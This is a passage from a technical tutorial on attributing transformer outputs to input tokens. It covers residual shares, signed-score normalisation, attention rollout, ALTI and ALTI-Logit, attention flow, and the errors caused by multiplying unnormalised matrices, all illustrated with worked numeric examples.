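Even when the half-and-half rule is applied correctly, its result can be far from a measured share. For example, the rule turns an attention row of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the third token into (0.35, 0.10, 0.55). If attention supplies 20% of the new state, the row becomes (0.14, 0.04, 0.82) instead, so the rule overstates the first token's share by a factor of 2.5 after a single layer. The 20% is only an illustration, but it gives the other two tokens a combined share of 18%, close to the average of 18.8%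 measured for BERT-base.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), a theoretical study of why transformers favour some positions over others, connects $\alpha$ to a physical quantity. It starts from $I + gM$, where the rows of $M$ add up to 1 and the gain $g$ is the size of the combined value and output matrices. The rows of this sum add up to $1+g$, because the residual connection adds signal and does not redistribute it. Dividing by $1+g$ gives the mixture above, with

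$$\alpha = \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

The half-and-half rule therefore assumes a gain of 1, so attention's output vector has the same length as the state it is added to. If attention's share is 20%, the gain is 0.25.

The length of an attention output relative to the state it joins changes with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this ratio in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The relative contribution of the layers was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. States get longer as each layer adds to them, and the outputs grow more slowly. A fixed $\alpha$ that suited the early layers would therefore overstate attention's contribution in most later layers.

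The share also varies between tokens in the same layer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a receiver hardly changes when it attends mainly to tokens with short value vectors. Giving attention half the credit in that case would be far too much. In some architectures, no simple fixed value works. DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta, multiplies each branch by learned factors, one per vector entry, so its residual weight isn't literally one half, as Rola notes.

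Measuring $\alpha$ for each receiver but keeping the attention weights for everything else corrects the diagonal but not the division among the other tokens. In the worked row, the attention vectors add up to (0.5, 0), which has length 0.5, and the old state has length 1.5, so $\alpha$ is 0.25. With attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the row becomes (0.2, 0.025, 0.775). If we instead add the old state to the sum as a vector before taking lengths, the scores are 1, 1 and 2 and the row is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which raises token b's share from 2.5% to 25%. Scores that already include the residual connection, such as ALTI or the norms with the residual added, avoid this mismatch and need no separate $\alpha$.

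Another weakness of lengths is that they ignore direction. Csordás and colleagues also measured the angle between what each layer writes and the state it writes to. In much of the first half of the network, the two pointed in partly opposite directions, which the researchers interpret as erasing earlier content. If attention writes exactly −0.25 times the old state, it gets 20% of the credit by length, although the new state is only a shorter copy of the old one.

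### Scores with a sign

Representing erasure and suppression requires negative scores. The scores in the previous section are never negative, but methods that use gradients, or that project contributions onto the output, keep the sign. Normalising by row sums can then be unreliable, because large positive and negative scores can cancel and leave a small sum.

Suppose that one source contributes +5 to a receiver and another −4.

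| Treatment | Result | Sum | What it implies about the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum | 5, −4 | 1 | it removed four times as much as was left in the end |
| Take absolute values first | 5/9, 4/9 | 1 | it had influence, as supporting sources do |
| Drop negatives first | 1, 0 | 1 | it did nothing |
| Divide by the positive total | 1, −0.8 | 0.2 | it cancelled four fifths of the support |

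Dividing each score by the sum gives signed shares and conserves the total, but it is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of +5 and −4.9 give shares of 50 and −49, while +4.9 and −5 give −49 and 50. This small change in the raw scores reverses the signs of both shares, so the supporting source looks like the suppressor. At +5 and −5, the sum is zero and the shares are undefined.

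Absolute values are a safe way to find which tokens mattered at all, but they can't show which tokens the model would have to ignore to become more confident.

Dropping negative scores is common. GAE, which *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) analyses, weights each attention map by the positive part of its gradient and then performs attention rollout. If every source in a row has a negative score, dropping the negatives leaves a row that sums to 0 and can't be normalised.

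Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, describe a case in which suppression is part of the mechanism. GPT-2 small, an early language model, tends to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Wang and colleagues had earlier found attention heads that use the second "Bob" to suppress that name. In GPT-2 small and five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, Chen and colleagues scored how much each token contributed to predicting the repeated name over the other one, as a percentage of all positive credit. The second mention scored −18.1%, −39.6% and −29.3% in three of the Pythia models, where a method that drops negatives would give it 0. In the other two and in GPT-2 small, its score was positive but lower than that of the first mention, so the sign alone does not always reveal the suppression.

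The sign seems to matter less on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues removed input tokens from 300 sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the predicted word. Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method that clips negative scores to zero much as ALTI does, separated important from unimportant tokens almost as well as their own signed method (0.084 against 0.085). A random order scored about 0. The test depends only on how the scores rank the tokens, and few of these sentences may have involved strong suppression.

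Another option is to divide by something other than the contributions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compute signed attributions between small pieces of a model's weight matrices and add them up over a dataset. They divide each total by how much the source mattered across the dataset and by the typical size of the target's activation. This divisor doesn't shrink when contributions cancel, but the resulting entries measure the strength of a connection, not fractions of a whole. They also compute a variant based on absolute values, because an influence of +5 on one text and −5 on another would otherwise cancel in the total.

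### A floor under the denominator

UNPACK, the method in Chen and colleagues' paper, traces the credit for a predicted word backwards through the model's components. It keeps the signs and prevents the denominator from getting too small. For contributions $r_1, r_2, \dots$ each share is $r_i/D$, with

$$D = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot \max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ \beta \sum_i |r_i|\Big).$$

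The second sum is the absolute mass, the total size of the contributions regardless of sign. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.8. For contributions of +5 and −4, the sum is 1 and the absolute mass is 9, so the denominator is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and the shares are about 0.69 and −0.56.

No single contribution can exceed the absolute mass, so no share can exceed $1/\beta$, which is 1.25. The absolute values of the shares also sum to at most 1.25. In this example, dividing by the plain sum would make that total 9. Ten such steps could multiply the size of the credit by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, whereas the floor limits the growth to a factor of about 9.3.

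With the soft floor, credit is no longer conserved exactly. The shares 0.69 and −0.56 add up to only 0.14, so 86% of the net credit that arrived at this step is lost. With $\beta$ at 0.8, even mild cancellation breaks conservation, because the floor takes effect as soon as the opposing contributions exceed one ninth of the supporting ones. (At +9 and −1 the sum and the floor are both 8.) Chen and colleagues write that credit is conserved "up to the soft floor", which makes the exception sound rarer than it is. The floor also does not remove the sign reversal. Contributions of +5 and −4.9 give 0.63 and −0.62, while +4.9 and −5 give −0.62 and 0.63.

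Some floor is clearly better than none. Chen and colleagues repeated the token-removal test on 15 short texts with different values of $\beta$. With no floor, the scores ranked the tokens usefully in 53% of the texts, where chance is 50%. With $\beta$ anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0, they did so in all 15 texts. At values above 1, the floor applies even when nothing cancels, so credit is lost at every step, yet the rankings were still useful. This is good evidence for capping amplification, but it doesn't show whether conservation matters, because a ranking can stay the same while the amounts shrink.

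### A comparison on human gaze

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026), the choice of normalisation changed the outcome of an experiment. The study used CLIP models, which measure how well a text matches an image, and an attribution method that scores every pair of word and image patch. These scores come from the whole model rather than one layer, and they are negative where the word and patch clash.

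The material came from a 1999 experiment with 18 images. People who hear "the boy will eat" look at the cake before anyone mentions it, and they do so less after "the boy will move". Shankar and colleagues tested whether attribution scores show the same pattern, using the target object's score minus the average score of the other objects. They compared four treatments of the scores in four models:

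| Treatment | Models with a significant effect before the object is named |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0 of 4 |
| Softmax | 2 of 4 |
| Shift so that the lowest score is 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Set negatives to 0 and rescale to a sum of 1 | 4 of 4 |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative attributions are unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task, but the results support a weaker claim. In the three models where shifting also worked, it gave lower p-values than dropping negatives did, so the advantage of dropping them comes from only one model. Shifting every object's score by the same amount can't change the difference between the target and the others. The improvement from 0 to 3 models therefore presumably comes from rescaling, which makes the 18 images comparable, rather than from how the negative scores were handled.

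Shankar and colleagues also left out a fifth model because it gave the target object a negative score as soon as the verb appeared. They compared the scores with where people look, which is different from what the model relies on.

Shifting can give credit to a source that contributed nothing, which this experiment could not reveal. If a third source contributes 0, shifting turns the scores +5, −4 and 0 into 9, 0 and 4, and dividing by the sum gives the third source 31% of the credit. Softmax depends on the unit of the scores. With only the original two sources, it gives the +5 almost all the credit, but if the scores were a hundred times smaller, the split would be 52 to 48.

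### The order of operations

Most of these steps give different results in a different order. For a matrix that will go into a product, this order avoids the main errors:

1. Decide how to treat negative scores.
2. Combine the heads.
3. Add the residual connection, with a measured share if there is one.
4. Remove small scores and special tokens, if at all.
5. Divide each row by its sum.

The decision about how to treat negative scores comes before averaging the heads because averaging can hide conflicts between them. If one head contributes +3 and another −3, their average is 0. Setting negative scores to zero first leaves 3 and 0, with an average of 1.5. The first result describes the layer's net contribution, and the second describes only the positive contributions of its heads. An analyst may want either, but the choice should be deliberate. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues,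 2026), a method for models that describe images in words, clips whole heads. It compares each head's largest gradient on image tokens with its largest gradient on text tokens, and gives the head a weight of zero if the text gradient is larger, before summing the heads.

Heads should also come together before their rows are rescaled. Suppose one head delivers vectors of length 8 and 2 from two sources, and a second delivers 0 and 0.1. Adding first and then normalising gives shares of 0.79 and 0.21. Normalising each head first turns the second head's tiny output into a full vote, and the average is 0.4 and 0.6. (This treats the lengths as if they simply add, whereas a norm-based score would add the vectors.)

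Special tokens cause the same problem even with attention weights, whose rows all add up to 1 at the start. Here are two heads with a separator token:

| | separator | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Removing the separator from the average and then rescaling gives token a 27% and token b 73%. Removing it from each head and rescaling before averaging gives token a 60% and token b 40%, because rescaling raises head 1's near-zero attention to token a to 1. Rola therefore finishes all averaging before removing special tokens and rescaling the rows.

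The residual connection raises a similar issue, because the result depends on whether it is added before or after the separator is removed. Suppose c gives 0.9 of its attention to the separator, 0.06 to a and 0.04 to itself. Under the half-and-half rule, adding the residual first and then removing the separator and rescaling leaves a with 5%. Removing the separator and rescaling before adding the residual leaves a with 30%. Separators tend to contribute short vectors, so the layer probably changed c very little, and 5% is the more plausible figure. Rola adds the residual after the removal, which suits a study of how content tokens mix among themselves, but warns that deleting tokens and rescaling produces a different system, whose results may not hold for the full set of tokens.

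Thresholds require scores on a common scale. A cut-off of 3 on the raw first layer of the running example would delete all of row c, whose scores are 1, 1 and 2, leaving a row that sums to zero and cannot be normalised. A cut-off on fractions treats the rows alike, but each row must be normalised before the threshold and again after it. If a row of (0.70, 0.22, 0.08) loses its last entry, the remaining entries sum to 0.92 and must be rescaled to (0.76, 0.24).

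Removing a special token from every layer also removes the paths that pass through it, such as the one from a through the separator to c. To keep those paths, an analyst can leave the token in every layer and drop its column only after multiplying the matrices. InterpretDL does this with the classification token of image models and doesn't rescale the remaining scores, so they add up to less than 1.

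Scaling for display belongs at the end. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) computes attention rollout for an image model and applies min-max normalisation only to the finished map. Applying it to each layer instead would set the smallest contribution in every matrix to zero and delete every path that uses it.

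## Multiplying the matrices from layer to layer

With every row divided by its sum, an analyst can multiply the matrices and read the result as shares of the input tokens. The standard recipe is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. Many later methods keep its multiplication and change only the scores. It needs one run of the model and has four steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads.
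2. Average the result with the identity matrix, which gives half of each receiver's credit to its own old state.
3. Start with the first layer's matrix and multiply it on the left by the second layer's, then by the third's, up to the last layer.
4. Read the row of the token of interest.

With $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ for the head average of layer $\ell$, the result is

$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12\big(I + \bar A^{(\ell)}\big).$$

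In a BERT classifier, the token of interest is the special token at the start of the text, whose final state feeds the classifier. In a model that generates text, it is the last token, whose final state predicts the next word. PyHealth, an open-source library for medical prediction models, follows these steps in its current code. The scores sum to 1 over the tokens that attention works on. When one of these tokens stands for a hospital visit with several diagnosis codes, the library gives each code the visit's full score, so the total over codes can exceed 1.

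A single row of the product can be computed by taking that row from the last layer's matrix, multiplying it by the matrix of the layer below, and continuing down to the input. For $n$ tokens, this takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer, compared with $n^3$ for ordinary multiplication of whole matrices. Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as proportional to $d \cdot n^2$ for $d$ layers, which matches the one-row version.

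### Which token contributed most to c

The scores in the running example already include the residual connection, so only the multiplication is left:

$$\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 & 0 \\ 0.52 & 0.28 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Token a therefore contributed most to c, with 52% of the credit. The six paths to c add up as follows.

| Input token | Position after layer 1 | Strength | Total for the token |
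|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | |
| a | b | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | |
| a | c | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.52 |
| b | b | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | |
| b | c | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.28 |
| c | c | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The score of 18 from the first raw table is now a share of 0.9, but it has little effect because position c takes only a fifth of its new state from position b. The second layer's matrix alone would have given a and c shares of 0.4 each. Their shares differ in the product because half of the state at position c had already come from a and b.

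### The order of multiplication

The later layer's matrix goes on the left because rows represent receivers. The sum then runs over the states between the two layers, which are receivers in layer 1 and sources for layer 2. Reversing the product would treat input tokens and final states as if they were the same thing.

In the running example, reversing the order changes row c to (0.575, 0.225, 0.20). The error is easy to miss, since a still comes first and rows a and b don't change at all. (Under a causal mask, each diagonal entry of the product is just the product of the diagonal entries, so the order can't affect it. In row b, the requirement that the row sum to 1 then fixes the only other entry.)

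Reversing the order causes larger errors in other cases. Suppose layer 1 replaces b's state with a copy of a's, and layer 2 replaces c's state with a copy of b's, leaving all other states unchanged. At the end, c holds a's content. The correct order gives c the row (1, 0, 0), but the reversed order gives it (0, 1, 0), which assigns all the credit to b instead of a. This example is a good test of whether code multiplies the matrices in the right order.

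Published formulas don't all multiply the layers in the same order. Rola and the ALTI paper put the first layer on the right, as here. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, print attention rollout as $\tilde A^{(1)}\tilde A^{(2)}\cdots\tilde A^{(L)}$, where $L$ is the final layer, and then read the row of the classification token. Their attention matrices have receivers in the rows, so the printed order is wrong, though their code may still multiply correctly.

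Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, give a product of the same form and also read a row of it, but they number the network's layers from the output back to the input. Their formula is correct if the transformer blocks are numbered the same way, making block 1 the top one, but the order of the product is reversed if the blocks follow the usual numbering.

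### Why the rows still sum to 1

Let $M$ and $N$ be row-stochastic matrices, and let $\mathbf 1$ be the column vector of ones. Then $M\mathbf 1 = \mathbf 1$, because every row of $M$ sums to 1.

1. Every entry of $MN$ is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it is non-negative.
2. $(MN)\mathbf 1 = M(N\mathbf 1) = M\mathbf 1 = \mathbf 1$, so every row of $MN$ sums to 1.

The same argument applies to any number of layers, so the 0.52 is a share of a fixed total at any depth, and an analyst can compare it with the other entries in its row and with the shares of other receivers. The entries can also be read as probabilities. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) treats the multiplied matrices as a Markov chain (a random walk) whose transition probabilities change at every step. A walker starts at c above layer 2, steps down to a, b or c with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4,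 and then steps down again according to layer 1. The walk ends at token a 52% of the time.

However, the proof uses no fact about transformers. Random shares would also multiply into rows that sum to 1, so checking the total can catch arithmetic errors but can't show whether the model relied on token a. When Biccari and colleagues applied rollout to transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, its ranking of the input variables agreed only weakly with a gradient-based ranking, apart from some of the variables near the top.

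The columns of the product don't sum to 1 either; in the running example they sum to 2.07, 0.73 and 0.20. Biccari and colleagues use column sums to rank the inputs, which suits their models because they average all the final states before making a prediction. In a model with a causal mask, column sums would rank early tokens higher simply because more receivers can draw on them.

### What averaging the heads loses

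Rollout averages the heads before it multiplies. With $A^{(\ell,h)}$ for head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and leaving the residual connection aside, the product of two averages is

$$\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)} = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{h} A^{(2,g)}A^{(1,h)}.$$

Multiplying the matrices pairs every head of the upper layer with every head of the lower layer and weights all the pairs equally. This would be correct if each upper head drew equally on the outputs of all the lower heads.

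Take two heads per layer. In layer 1, head 1 copies a to position b, and elsewhere each token attends to itself. Head 2 makes every token attend to itself. In layer 2, head 1 makes every token attend to itself, and head 2 copies position b to position c, with the other tokens attending to themselves. The four pairs give c these rows:

| Layer 2 head | Layer 1 head | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
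| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Now suppose that head 2 of layer 2 picks up only what head 2 of layer 1 wrote at position b. Then nothing from position a reaches c, and the correct row is (0, 0.5, 0.5). If it instead picks up only what head 1 wrote, the correct row is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The averaged matrices are the same in both cases, so their product gives position a a share of 25% in both, although the correct share is 0 in the first case and 50% in the second.

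Heads can be selective in this way because each reads a state through its own value matrix, which may discard the directions that an earlier head writes in. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) represents the link from head $h$ to the values of a later head $h'$ by the matrix product $W_{OV}^{h'}W_{OV}^{h}$, ignoring layer normalisation and the MLP. If that product is zero, nothing that $h$ wrote passes through $h'$. Similar products describe how $h$ changes the queries and keys of $h'$, an influence that rollout would omit even if it kept the heads separate.

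Keeping every combination of heads separate is impractical, since a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has $12^{12}$ combinations, nearly nine trillion. Following one head number through the layers takes little computation, but the architecture doesn't link head 3 of one layer to head 3 of the next. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) traced single heads this way in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. They report that heads tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer in practice, but advise caution because each head has access to the output of all the heads in the layers below.

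Averaging the heads also blurs the pattern within a layer. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026), a paper on brain-imaging data, proves that when heads attend to separate sets of tokens, their average attends to all the sets and has higher entropy. If one head gives all its weight to token a and another to token b, each has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of one bit.

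The same problem arises when averaging over many texts. Biccari and colleagues multiply the matrices for each text before averaging the products, so each text's first-layer matrix is multiplied by its own second-layer matrix.

### ALTI+ for encoder-decoder models

Rollout assumes a single stack of layers. A translation model with the original transformer design has two: an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer uses self-attention to draw on the target prefix (the part of the translation already written) and a second attention step, called cross-attention, to draw on the encoder's final states. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) extended ALTI to this case, under the name ALTI+, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*.

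The ALTI formula scores the cross-attention step at each decoder position. The resulting row has one entry for each encoder state and one for the residual connection, which carries the self-attention output. Suppose the encoder states get 0.3 in total and the residual gets 0.7. If the self-attention step assigned shares of 0.4 and 0.6 to two prefix tokens, those tokens get 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Each decoder layer $\ell$ then has a matrix $E^{(\ell)}$ of shares from the encoder and a matrix $D^{(\ell)}$ of shares from the prefix. When the two matrices are placed side by side, each row sums to 1.

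Let $C$ be the product of the encoder's own matrices, latest on the left. The contributions of the sentence being translated, $S$, build up layer by layer, and those of the prefix, $P$, are a plain product:

$$S^{(\ell)} = E^{(\ell)}C + D^{(\ell)}S^{(\ell-1)}, \quad S^{(0)} = 0, \qquad P = D^{(L)}\cdots D^{(1)}.$$

The first term is the encoder's direct contribution to layer $\ell$, and the second is the contribution that reaches the layer through decoder states that already include encoder contributions. This is rollout on a larger matrix with an identity block for the encoder states, so for each position the rows of $S$ and $P$ together still sum to 1.

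The second term has a large effect. If every position in every layer takes 30% from the encoder and 70% from the prefix, the prefix tokens account for only $0.7^6$, or 12%, of the attribution after six layers. The other 88% traces back to the original sentence, although each layer takes only 30% from it directly.

Ferrando and colleagues applied the method to a six-layer German–English model and a multilingual model with a twelve-layer encoder. In the last encoder layer, the token at the same position accounted for 41% of a state on average in the German–English model and over 47% in the multilingual one. Both figures are far above the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured with gradients in BERT, but the models and the scores differ. Ferrando and colleagues also found that attention to the end-of-sentence marker and the final full stop let information from the target prefix through.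 With raw cross-attention weights, which include no residual entry, those two tokens would get the credit instead.

### ALTI-Logit

A row of the composed matrix describes a state, but people usually want to explain a predicted word. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) connect the two through the logit, the score that a language model gives each word in its vocabulary and that a softmax then turns into a probability. The logit is linear in the last token's final state (with the final normalisation held fixed, where there is one), and that state is the sum of what the layers added to it. So the logit splits into the amounts that each layer added, and each attention block's amount splits further among the positions it drew on.

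Those positions hold mixed states, which is where the composed matrix comes in. Let $u_j^{(\ell)}$ be the amount that attention in layer $\ell$ added to the logit by way of position $j$, and $R^{(\ell-1)}$ the product of the ALTI matrices below that layer, with $R^{(0)} = I$. The credit of input token $s$ is

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_j u^{(\ell)}_j\, R^{(\ell-1)}_{js}.$$

Put a third layer on top of the running example, and let its attention add 2 to the logit by way of position a, −1 by way of b and 5 by way of c. The composed matrix divides these amounts:

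| Position | Logit added | to token a | to token b | to token c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1 | −0.55 | −0.45 | 0 |
| c | 5 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

Without the composed matrix, token c would get 5 of the 6 logits, but with it c gets 1 and a gets about 4. The total stays at 6 because the rows sum to 1, and the minus sign remains because only the matrix has to be non-negative. The formula leaves out what the MLPs add to the logit. An analyst can also apply the method to the difference between two logits to explain, for instance, why the model preferred "has" to "have".

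Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 and other models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They used sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the word that determines the prediction, and checked how high each method ranked that word. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that skips the composed matrix both did better than the gradient and deletion methods, with similar results overall. ALTI-Logit had a clear advantage over the simpler version mainly in subject-verb agreement, where the determining word can be far from the verb. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from splitting the logit, and multiplying the matrices seems to help over longer distances. Using this test also means assuming that the models follow the grammatical rule, which they might not.

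### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow in the same paper as rollout. Instead of multiplying the matrices, it treats each share as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that can flow between it and the final state when no pipe carries more than its capacity and, at every point in between, as much flows out as in. Abnar explains in a blog post that a single path is then as strong as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the shares along the path.

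In the running example, the three paths between a and c have capacities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.25, so a scores 0.75. Token b scores 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and c scores 0.4. The order is the same as in the product, but the ratios are smaller (a scores 1.7 times as much as b, compared with 1.9 times in the product). The scores add up to 1.6 because each token's flow is computed separately over the whole network, so different tokens use the same capacity. With more layers, the paths of a single token can also share edges, and adding up the path capacities would then exceed what those edges can carry. In that case, the score has to be computed with a maximum-flow algorithm.

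On Abnar and Zuidema's verb-number model, the rank correlation with the effect of replacing each token was as follows.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Flow reaches its plateau at layer 3 and rollout at layer 5, and by the last layer they are level. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 comes from adding the identity matrix, which raises the classification token's score for itself. Composing layers can't cause this drop, because there is only one layer at that point. On a sentiment classifier that is a smaller relative of BERT, all three methods had correlations with gradients of 0.14 or less. The evidence for preferring either method to attention weights therefore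 comes mostly from one small model from 2020.

Attention flow also requires a lot of computation, which grows as $d^2 n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, while rollout's grows as $d \cdot n^2$. For 12 layers and 100 tokens, that is about 14 billion for attention flow and 120,000 for rollout. For 80 layers and 10,000 tokens, attention flow's figure is $6.4 \times 10^{19}$. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it was too slow. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network by skipping or merging layers and grouping tokens, though this gives a cruder answer. They also extend the method to models with a causal mask. There they divide each flow by a factor that depends on the token's position, so that uniform attention would give every token the same score.

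### Attention flow and Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player gets the average amount that they add to the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join. No other rule gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, treats interchangeable players alike, and adds up correctly across games while paying out the whole payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow inherits these guarantees under three conditions:

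- All the players are tokens in the same layer.
- The payoff is the total flow through the network.
- The flow is computed once, for the whole network, and stays fixed when a player leaves.

Under these conditions, removing a token lowers the payoff by exactly the flow through it, regardless of which other tokens are present. Its average contribution therefore equals that flow.

Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Whichever joins first adds 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Computing the flow once does not show this competition, and the algorithm may give one token 0.5 and the other 0, although they are interchangeable. They instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. They acknowledge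 that this makes the result trivially a Shapley value. In the running example, the payoff would be 1.6, which counts some of the capacity more than once.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, show that many flows can reach the same maximum, and often do in practice. The size of a maximum flow is unique, so computing a separate flow for each token gives definite scores. But a single flow for all tokens can divide the credit in infinitely many ways. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a logarithmic penalty that keeps the flow in every pipe away from its limits, which leaves exactly one solution. In the example of the two competing tokens, this solution would give each token the same amount.

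Being a Shapley value guarantees less than it seems to. Any fixed list of scores is the Shapley value of the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. That includes the rollout row (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that rollout values can't be Shapley values, but their proof allows only a payoff in which each token adds the attention it gives to others. To guarantee anything about the model, the payoff would have to be based on the model's prediction with some of the tokens removed. Total flow doesn't meet this condition, because it depends only on the capacities, which come from a single run with every token present.

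## Distortions from multiplying unnormalised matrices

In rollout and ALTI, every row already sums to 1 when the multiplication starts. An analyst who skips that step in the running example and multiplies the raw tables gets

$$A^{(2)}A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 & 0 \\ 18 & 54 & 0 \\ 12 & 20 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the last row by its sum of 36 gives (0.33, 0.56, 0.11). Token b now has the largest share, whereas the normalised matrices gave (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), with a largest. The ranking for receiver b also flips, from 0.55 for a and 0.45 for b to 0.25 for a and 0.75 for b.

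### Where the extra weight comes from

Write $s_k$ for the sum of row $k$ in the first table. Each raw score is a share multiplied by that sum, $A^{(1)}_{kj} = s_k \hat A^{(1)}_{kj}$, so

$$\big(A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\big)_{ij} = \sum_k \big(A^{(2)}_{ik}\, s_k\big)\, \hat A^{(1)}_{kj}.$$

The first-layer shares in this sum are correct, but each second-layer score has an extra factor, namely the first-layer row sum of the token it points to. After a final normalisation, the weight of position $k$ in the state of receiver $i$ is

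$$w_{ik} = \frac{A^{(2)}_{ik}\, s_k}{\sum_m A^{(2)}_{im}\, s_m}.$$

For receiver c the numbers are as follows.

| Source position | Layer 2 score | Correct weight | Row sum in layer 1 | Score × row sum | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 0.22 |
| b | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 0.56 |
| c | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 0.22 |

The weight of position b almost triples. Since 90% of the state at b came from token b itself, token b overtakes a.

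Normalising only at the end can't undo this, because it divides 12, 20 and 4 by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. There is also no way to tell from the finished row how much of the 20 came from the extra factor.

The top layer is an exception. Row c of the second table sums to 5, which multiplies every entry in the final row, so the last division cancels it. In a network with $L$ layers, only the first $L-1$ need normalising before the multiplication.

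The factors accumulate with more layers. A score in layer 3 would be multiplied by the source position's row sum in the raw product of all the layers below, which is the total strength of all paths that reach that position. In the example, these totals are 20, 72 and 36, so position b would count 3.6 times as much as a in layer 3, even though their rows in the second table have nearly equal sums (6 and 5). Most of that difference comes from the 18 in layer 1.

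### When the omission is harmless

If all rows of a layer have the same sum, every score in the next layer is multiplied by the same factor and only the overall scale changes. Suppose b's scores in the first table had been 0.4 and 3.6 instead of 2 and 18. Its shares would be the same, but all three rows would sum to 4. The last row of the raw product would be (10.4, 5.6, 4). Dividing it by its sum gives exactly (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

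Attention rollout meets this condition because the softmax makes every row of attention weights sum to 1. Chefer and colleagues write rollout with the factors $I + \bar A^{(\ell)}$, without dividing by 2. Each row of a factor then sums to 2, so the product of the $L$ factors is $2^L$ times the rollout matrix. For 12 layers, this makes every entry 4,096 times larger but leaves all the shares unchanged.

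Weighting heads differently is also safe if each head uses one weight for all receivers. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) weights each head by the strength of its attention to image tokens and sets the largest weight in each layer to 1. Every receiver's combined row then has the same sum. For the old state to get half the credit, an analyst still has to rescale these rows before adding the identity matrix.

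Nearly equal row sums cause a small error in each layer. If the largest sum in a layer is 10% above the smallest, the extra factors can change the ratio between two sources in the next layer by at most 10%. In a 12-layer model, eleven such layers could together change it by a factor of up to $1.1^{11}$, about 2.9. This worst case requires the large sums to keep falling along the same paths.

### Growth and decay over many layers

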